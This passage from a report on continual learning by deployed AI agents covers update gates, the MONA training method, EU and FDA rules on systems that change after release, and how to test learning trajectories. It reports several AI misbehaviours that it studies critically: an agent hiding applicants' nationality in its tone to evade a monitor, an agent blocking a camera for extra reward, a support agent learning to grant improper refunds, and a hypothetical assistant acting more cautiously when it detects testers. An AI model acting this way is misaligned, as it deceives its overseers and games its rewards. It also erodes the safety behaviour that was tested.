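5. They test the new version on new tasks, old tasks and safety requirements.
6. They release it only if it meets standards set in advance, and keep earlier versions in case they need to go back.

For high-risk work, developers start testing in simulation or a restricted space. They still seek instructive experience, weighing how much they expect to learn from new data against its cost and risk. But people rather than the robot can choose which data to collect, so the robot doesn't need to prefer instructive tasks.

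Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner*, measured what a gate catches and its drawbacks. They trained a simulated two-armed robot in four runs of 13 update rounds each. In three rounds per run, they deliberately damaged the new version by adding random noise to its weights. The gate tested the old and new versions 30 times each and accepted the new one only if its average reward was no more than 10% lower than the old one's.

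The gate rejected all 12 damaged versions, which was almost certain because the researchers had chosen enough noise to make the damage exceed the gate's limit. It also rejected 22.5% of the undamaged versions, which is a more informative result. Some of those may have been worse too, since ordinary training can also make a robot worse. Without a gate, the damaged versions reduced reward by 14.5% on average.

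Qin and colleagues also tried releasing every version and restoring the old one if reward fell more than 15% below its recent level. This caught nine of the 12 damaged versions and never restored an old version unnecessarily. All three misses were in the same run, where the drops stayed within the 15% limit. Rollback is therefore more useful as a backup to the gate than as a replacement for it.

A gate that compares each version only with the previous one can let small losses accumulate. If the gate allows a 10% drop in performance, five such drops in a row would all pass and leave the agent at 59% of its original level. Its refusals of harmful requests could weaken in the same way. To prevent this, a developer can also compare every new version with a fixed earlier one.

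But a gate can also be too strict. In *F4R* (2026), a robot learned from its failures over two rounds of deployment and retraining. After the first round, its success rate rose from 65% to 100% at putting fruit in a basket but fell from 60% to 50% at putting a cup on a coaster. After the second, the rates were 95% and 90%. A gate that allowed no task to get worse would have rejected the first update, but the second round used the robot's failures with that version to improve it.

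Developers also need to measure how much useful work an agent can still do under a limit. Qin and colleagues built a separate safety system that screened the robot's movements. On five of six tasks, it reduced rule violations by 98–100%, but it blocked so many movements that the robot completed no tasks. The original test missed this because it counted only violations, not completed tasks. Similarly, a filter that deleted every lesson would look perfect if the developer counted only the bad lessons that got through.

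### Rewarding only the current step

A developer can let an agent learn but not reward it for later gains. An agent trained this way may neglect anything whose benefits come later, including things its developer wants. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose a solution in *MONA*, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". They train the agent to maximize only the reward for its current step, but an overseer adds to that reward when an action seems likely to be useful later.

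$$\text{Ordinary training: } r_i + \gamma r_{i+1} + \gamma^2 r_{i+2} + \dots \qquad\qquad \text{MONA: } r_i^I + r_i^A$$

Here $r_i^I$ is the immediate reward at step $i$, and $r_i^A$ is the approval of the overseer, which can be a person or another AI system. The overseer must base its approval on a prediction of what the action will lead to, without looking at what it led to.

In one experiment, an agent running Gemini 1.5 Flash first rewrote made-up loan applications to leave out the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected each one using only the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the first step. The researchers designed the data so that cash flow indicated the correct decision 70% of the time and nationality 100% of the time.

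With ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent scored higher than it could have without using nationality, yet it hardly ever triggered the monitor. It had learned to hide the applicant's nationality in its tone. For example, it described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and an English applicant's identical finances with suspicion. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, the agent did much worse, which showed that its decisions depended on nationality.

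The MONA agent received the same rewards at each step, but its first step got no credit for the decision that followed. It scored about as well as an agent can without using nationality, and changing the nationality made no difference to its results.

An agent that writes a slanted summary is rewarded for it only at the next step. An instructive bug is similar, because its lesson helps the agent in later tasks. If each task counts as one step, MONA training should therefore not reinforce choosing such a bug for its later benefit, even though that benefit still exists. Farquhar and colleagues didn't test this, but they prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards when it chooses its current action.

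The overseer can restore the incentive to learn particular lessons. In the 10-versus-6 example, an overseer who thinks the lesson will be useful could add 5 points to the novel task, raising it to 11, and the agent would learn to choose it. Adding only 3 points would raise it to 9, and the agent would learn to choose the routine task, even if a hundred tasks followed. With such bonuses, the agent seeks experience only when the overseer expects it to be useful.

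This works only if the approval doesn't depend on results. In another version of the loan experiment, the researchers based approval on what a frozen copy of the model decided after reading the summary. The agent again learned to hide nationality in its tone, this time to influence the frozen copy. Similarly, an overseer who approved a task after measuring how much the agent had improved would be rewarding investment in later ability. SEAL's reward has this effect because it depends on a test given after the model has updated itself.

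The credit horizon can be any length from one step to the whole job. The researchers varied it in a simple grid world where an agent had to push one block into a hole but could earn extra reward by blocking a camera and pushing in a second block. With accurate approval, an agent that looked only one step ahead did the task properly. With less accurate approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to succeed at all, but if the horizon was too long, it learned to block the camera.

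MONA has other limits. It doesn't prevent an agent from gaming the reward within a single step, for example by exaggerating how much a task will teach it to win approval. It also doesn't guarantee that the agent will be short-sighted, since a model may have learned to plan ahead in earlier training. And if a developer compares several MONA agents after a month of learning and copies the best, that selection could again favour agents that invest in learning, much as population-based training favoured cooperation. Context swapping wouldn't prevent this, because agents keep what they have learned when they are swapped.

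Farquhar and colleagues also expect the agent to perform worse, because it won't learn good strategies that the overseer can't recognise. Their example is a 2016 move by the Go program AlphaGo that looked like a mistake to experts but turned out to be brilliant. For the same reason, a MONA agent might never learn to choose an unusual task if nobody foresees the value of what it would teach. In 2025, they thought the method was probably unnecessary for the systems of the time and intended it for much more capable ones.

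### The case for never freezing an agent

The simplest way to remove the incentive to learn is to stop all lasting updates. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) argue in *Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual* that this is usually a mistake if an agent keeps receiving a reliable measure of how well it is doing. They start from the idea that the world is too complicated for any agent to learn everything it needs before release. The world also keeps changing because of the agent's own actions, outside causes, changes in what people want from the agent, and situations that nobody saw in training. Unless the agent can reach the best possible policy, it can always do better by continuing to learn.

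One example is Lyft, which matches passengers with drivers. Each match moves a driver to another part of the city, which affects the matches available later, and demand changes with the time of day and events such as concerts. In 2021, Lyft introduced a system that kept learning from the results of its matches. Before releasing it everywhere, Lyft tested it by repeatedly switching between the new system and the old one. The new system brought in over $30 million in extra revenue a year and reduced pickup times.

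Behdin and colleagues accept that some systems, such as a program that already plays checkers perfectly, don't need to keep learning. They also limit their argument to cases where the agent receives reliable feedback. That may exclude a home robot, which may rarely receive any information about whether it did a good job.

They answer the safety objection by arguing that a frozen agent isn't necessarily safe. Developers can test it thoroughly before release, but the results become less relevant as the world changes. A robot arm may become inaccurate as its joints wear out, even though its program is the same. People then have to notice the problem and retrain the arm, and it may do harm before they do. A continual learner could also adapt to new safety rules without waiting for a complete retraining.

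This is a good argument against freezing an agent and forgetting about it, but it doesn't show that ungated learning is safer than regular, tested updates. Behdin and colleagues themselves recommend continuous monitoring and a fallback policy for unexpected behavior. They disagree with the gated loop mainly over who decides when to update. The gated loop makes the agent wait for a test, while they want the agent to decide when and how it learns, because people may react too slowly or miss useful changes.

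The customer-service agent illustrates the risk of letting it decide. The agent received a rating after every conversation, the kind of feedback that seems to justify continual learning, and it learned to grant refunds it should have refused. Behdin and colleagues could reply that such ratings aren't trustworthy, but a developer may not find this out until the agent has learned to exploit them. This is a reason to test updates even when the feedback looks reliable.

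The amount of improvement lost by freezing an agent varies a lot. The robot in *F4R* would have stayed at an average success rate of 62.5% instead of reaching 92.5%. A developer can avoid some of this loss by freezing only the weights. In the experiment by Mirtaheri and colleagues described earlier, replaying past attempts raised the success rate by about 20 percentage points, and also training the weights added only about 2 more. For closely related tasks like those, text alone can provide most of the benefit of learning. An agent with frozen weights still needs to be tested, since SE-Agent's weights were frozen when it began refusing fewer harmful requests.

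Neither Lyft's system nor Cursor Tab shows that an agent must be free to choose its tasks to benefit from continual learning. Cursor Tab learns from whatever code its users are writing. A developer can therefore let an agent learn from its assigned work while people decide which extra experience is worth collecting. The developer then loses whatever the agent might have gained by choosing better than people do. If the theory of choosing problems discussed earlier is a good guide, this loss will grow as the agent improves.

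## Rules on learning after release

The limits described so far are voluntary for developers. Some rules already apply to systems that change after release, but lawmakers wrote most of them for products that don't change after testing.

To compare these rules, suppose a company's agent picks its own work from a queue. It reads only data it has permission to read and finishes what it starts, but it repeatedly picks the tasks it learns most from, so routine tasks wait longer. The rules that apply depend on what the agent is for. An agent that fixes bugs comes under very different rules from one that screens job applications.

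### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act covers systems that keep learning after release. It defines an AI system as one that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", according to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which reproduces the law as amended. But the Act's strictest requirements apply only to high-risk systems, which include safety components of some regulated products and systems used for certain purposes in eight areas, including employment, education and law enforcement. An agent that ranks job applicants is high-risk, for example, but one that fixes ordinary software bugs usually isn't.

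The provider of a high-risk system, normally the company that develops it, must carry out a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the Act's requirements, such as those on accuracy, risk management and human oversight. Under Article 43, providers of hiring systems do this themselves, without an outside body. The following provisions cover changes to the system after the assessment.

| Provision | Content | Applies from |
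|---|---|---|
| Article 3(23) | Defines a substantial modification | 2 February 2025 |
| Article 43(4) | Requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, but exempts learning that the provider planned for | 2 August 2026 |
| Article 15(4) | Requires providers to limit feedback loops in systems that keep learning | 2 December 2027 for the eight areas, 2 August 2028 for regulated products |

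The European Union set the last two dates in July 2026, when it postponed the requirements for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. Article 43(4) already formally applies, but it has little effect until the requirements that an assessment checks come into force.

A system already on the market by then is exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A hiring agent released in November 2027 might therefore keep learning for years without having to meet the requirements, unless authorities treat what it learns as a significant change in its design.

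**Feedback loops.** Under Article 15(4), developers of high-risk systems that keep learning must eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. The appliedAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* gives the example of a hiring tool that is biased against one group of applicants. Fewer of them get jobs, and when the company retrains the tool on the results, the bias grows. This matters for agents that choose their own work because they also choose some of the data they will learn from, although the provision covers that choice only if the result is biased.

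A change after release is a **substantial modification** if the provider didn't foresee or plan it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. The system then needs a new assessment. For systems that keep learning, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented are exempt. Recital 128, part of the Act's explanatory text, adds that the provider must have assessed those changes.

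A provider can therefore describe planned learning in its first assessment. It might state that its hiring agent will retrain every month on new applications, that the agent's accuracy will stay between 85% and 95%, and that selection rates for men and women will stay within three percentage points of each other. If accuracy then rose from 88% to 93% and the other conditions held, the provider would have a good case that the agent needed no new assessment.

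CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), an analysis from a Brussels research centre, shows how hard it can be to tell whether a change to a system is substantial. It gives the example of a tool assessed for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. If the company starts using the tool to judge existing staff for promotion, feeds it their attendance records and has it analyse videos, the change is probably substantial. If the company only retrains it on the past year's applications, and its accuracy shifts slightly between demographic groups, the answer is less clear. Providers can also choose how broadly to define the original assessment, and a broad one leaves more room for later learning. In June 2026 the European Commission was still preparing guidelines on these questions.

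A change that is harmless in one system can also cause harm in another. In CERRE's hospital example, one system scores patients' risk before surgery, and another uses the scores to decide how readily to raise an alarm afterwards. An update makes the first system more accurate for elderly patients and stays within that system's plan. The second system now receives scores unlike those it was tested on, and may get worse at spotting patients in trouble, even though nobody has changed it. Agents with a shared memory could have the same problem, because a lesson that suits the agent that learned it may mislead the others.

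The comparison with an earlier assessment is usually impossible for general-purpose agents because they haven't had one. A general office assistant might start ranking job candidates as part of a larger task, even though nobody deployed it for that. CERRE considers the Act's rule on changes of purpose poorly suited to such cases because the rule assumes that a person or company chose the new purpose.

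The Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and review experience of their use after release, to see whether anything needs correcting. According to one of its recitals, this monitoring is key to dealing with risks from systems that continue to learn. The Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans by September 2027, and its advice on what to record could matter a good deal for agents that choose their own work.

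### Medical devices in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also lets manufacturers include a predetermined change control plan in an application to sell a device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without applying again for each one (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). The FDA (2024) recommends that the plan describe both the intended changes and the methods behind them.

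Suppose a device looks for signs of pneumonia in chest X-rays. Its plan allows the manufacturer to retrain it on images from new scanners, as long as the new version still catches at least 90% of cases in a fixed test and raises no more false alarms than before. A version that meets both conditions can go straight to hospitals. The manufacturer can't use this plan to release a version that also looks for lung cancer, however accurate it is, because that is a new use and needs a new application.

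The FDA reviews the plan before it authorises the device, whereas a company in the EU can approve its own plan for a hiring agent. The law firm Knobbe Martens points out that the FDA's guidance isn't legally binding. But the law does require a device to be authorised, so a manufacturer can't ignore the limits of its plan.

Both systems resemble a gated update. They mainly regulate how a product changes, rather than how it got the experience that changed it.

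### What developers ask of their own models

Most coding agents fall outside the EU's high-risk requirements and the FDA's rules. Their developers' own rules apply to them most directly.

*Claude's Constitution* (2026), which Anthropic uses in training, describes the values and behaviour the company wants from its model Claude. A few hard constraints, such as never helping with a biological attack, apply whatever anyone tells Claude. Anthropic means these for flagrant cases and relies on Claude's judgment for everything else. In unclear situations, it wants Claude to strongly prefer conventional, expected behaviour.

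The constitution also asks Claude not to seek power in unauthorised ways or influence its own training in ways that the people it answers to have prohibited or would prohibit if asked. The second request could apply to an agent that picks instructive work if its developer later trains it on that work. But every agent whose work becomes training data influences its training to some extent. A developer would probably object to an agent that delayed urgent tasks to learn more, but might well approve of one that chose the more instructive of two equally urgent bugs.

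OpenAI's corresponding document, the Model Spec, has a rule closer to this case. Versions from 2025 prohibit a model from pursuing goals of its own as ends in themselves, such as accumulating computing power, data or credentials. Whether an agent breaks this rule depends on why it acts. An agent that pursued learning for its own sake would break it, but one that studied a program to do its user's next ten tasks better arguably wouldn't, even if both made the same choices.

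Both documents give instructions, which can't stop an agent that doesn't follow them. Anthropic acknowledges that training is difficult and that Claude's behaviour might not always match the constitution. In *Instrumental Choices*, agents sometimes took shortcuts despite clear instructions not to.

The rules a developer can enforce are usually limits on access. If an agent doesn't have permission to read the payroll files, the computer blocks the request, whatever the agent's reasons. No similar control prevents an agent from learning more than its job requires, because it learns from the same files it needs for its work.

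### Why a test result expires

Rules that depend on testing before release assume that users will get the system the testers saw. To show how this assumption can fail, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot, whose weights change as people use it. Before release, CodeBot refuses to write malware and has only limited knowledge of how to exploit security flaws.

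Over the next six months, security researchers discuss such flaws with CodeBot for legitimate reasons, and it learns more about attacks. Other users object when it refuses a request, often because they have a good reason for asking. CodeBot learns that people who object are usually legitimate, and it refuses less often. It may also learn to recognise the formal, systematic questions that testers ask, and behave more cautiously when it sees them. The original report no longer describes CodeBot accurately, even though nobody has attacked it.

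A model that is tested more often might learn from the tests and get better at passing them without becoming safer. Chan raises the same concern in *What happens after we solve continual learning?* and adds that current tests are too expensive to run continually. She suggests that classifiers that check a model's outputs as it works might still be useful, though probably not sufficient.

The Oxford group proposes limiting how far a system may drift from the version that testers approved, and retesting it if it drifts further. It also proposes logging what the system has learned and giving regulators a continuous view of its behaviour. The group says none of these ideas is fully developed. One difficulty with a drift limit is deciding what to measure, since a small change in what an agent refuses might matter more than a large change in how it formats code.

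The Oxford group applies its argument only to changes in weights. But text that an agent has saved can also make a test result out of date, as SE-Agent's drop in refusals suggests.

### Testing the whole course of learning

In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues count memory, and even what a model picks up within one long session, as continual learning. They want testers to study how a system's abilities and tendencies change with experience, which they call its behavioural trajectory. Testers would try to find out which kinds of behaviour the system could develop, and to predict how a particular copy will develop.

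For the first aim, they propose putting the system through long series of controlled interactions before release. Testers can write the inputs, simulate users who react to the system, or let the system choose what comes next. At intervals, the testers pause the system's learning and test it. For the second aim, they propose using the results to train a monitor that predicts how a released copy will behave after further experience and estimates how uncertain that prediction is.

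The length of the series matters. A trial of 50 rounds might have approved the customer-service agent that went on to grant unreasonable refunds.

Pacchiardi and colleagues describe two obstacles that could remain even in long trials. One is chaotic sensitivity, familiar from weather forecasting, in which tiny differences grow until prediction becomes impossible. If the error in a forecast doubled every session, an error of 0.1% would exceed 100% after ten sessions. Measuring the agent ten times as precisely at the start would extend the useful forecast by only three or four sessions. The other is that a system may settle into any of several lasting patterns of behaviour, depending on its early experience, and testers may not see all of them in the trials. If 2% of copies ended up in a harmful pattern, there would be a 36% chance that it appeared in none of fifty independent trials, and testers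 would need about 150 trials to reduce that chance to 5%.

Nobody yet knows how common these obstacles are in real agents, but Ye and colleagues found differences between repeated runs that suggest the obstacles deserve attention. Pacchiardi and colleagues recommend starting with today's systems and using the results to design learning methods that are easier to test. For example, they suggest updates that make small differences shrink instead of grow, and automatic stops that pause or reverse learning. They also suggest that designers could adjust the choice of intrinsic objectives, such as curiosity.

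*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) drew on a meeting of more than 100 participants from 13 countries. It says that reports should document the system that was tested, because an agent's test results may depend heavily on its setup, including its tools and memory. If the agent keeps learning, this description goes out of date as its memory fills.

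A companion report on agents sets out ten principles, including giving an agent only the access it needs, keeping records that others can audit, and monitoring it while it runs. None of the ten is mainly about learning. The document also calls for ways to measure how far AI is automating AI research, which has more to do with self-improvement across a whole company than with how a single agent chooses its tasks. It sets research priorities and creates no legal duties.

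### Would anyone notice the agent's preference?

The agent that picks instructive work breaks no rule about access. Whether anyone would detect its preference depends on what they examine.

| Rule or proposal | Bug-fixing agent | Hiring agent |
|---|---|---|
| EU rule on feedback loops | Doesn't apply | Only if its choices produce biased results |
| EU rule on substantial modification | Doesn't apply | Only if it learns something outside the planned changes |
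| EU monitoring after release | Doesn't apply | Possibly, if the provider reviews which applications it picks |
| Limits on access | No | No |
| Developers' written rules | The model might restrain itself, but nobody would be alerted | Same |
| Limit on drift from the tested version | Would detect large changes in behaviour, but not their cause | Same |
| Trials in which the agent chooses its next task | Possibly, before release | Same |

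The EU rules could affect the hiring agent indirectly. Suppose it learns most from applicants with unusual careers and deals with them first. If such careers are more common among people who have moved from abroad, they will tend to get decisions earlier than other applicants. The provider might discover this while checking for bias, and would then have to look into how the agent orders its work. The check would not find this difference if unusual careers were equally common in every group.

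Faster learning could also cause either agent to be retested sooner. An agent that learns a lot from each task might reach a drift limit in two months instead of six, and the testers would then examine it again. But they would test what it can do and what it refuses, so an agent that had become better at its job without becoming less safe would pass.

The trials that Pacchiardi and colleagues propose come closest to a direct check, because they can let the system choose its own inputs. Testers would still need to match the tasks as carefully as in the test with two bugs, and to account for the possibility that an agent explores differently when it suspects it is being tested.

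After release, the company would need a record of the tasks the agent passed over as well as those it picked. An ordinary log records only that the agent fixed 200 bugs. If the company also recorded the full queue at each choice, an auditor could check whether the agent had left more urgent bugs waiting and whether the ones it chose had made its later work easier. The EU's monitoring duty could justify keeping such a record for a hiring agent, but keeping one for a bug-fixing agent would be up to the company.
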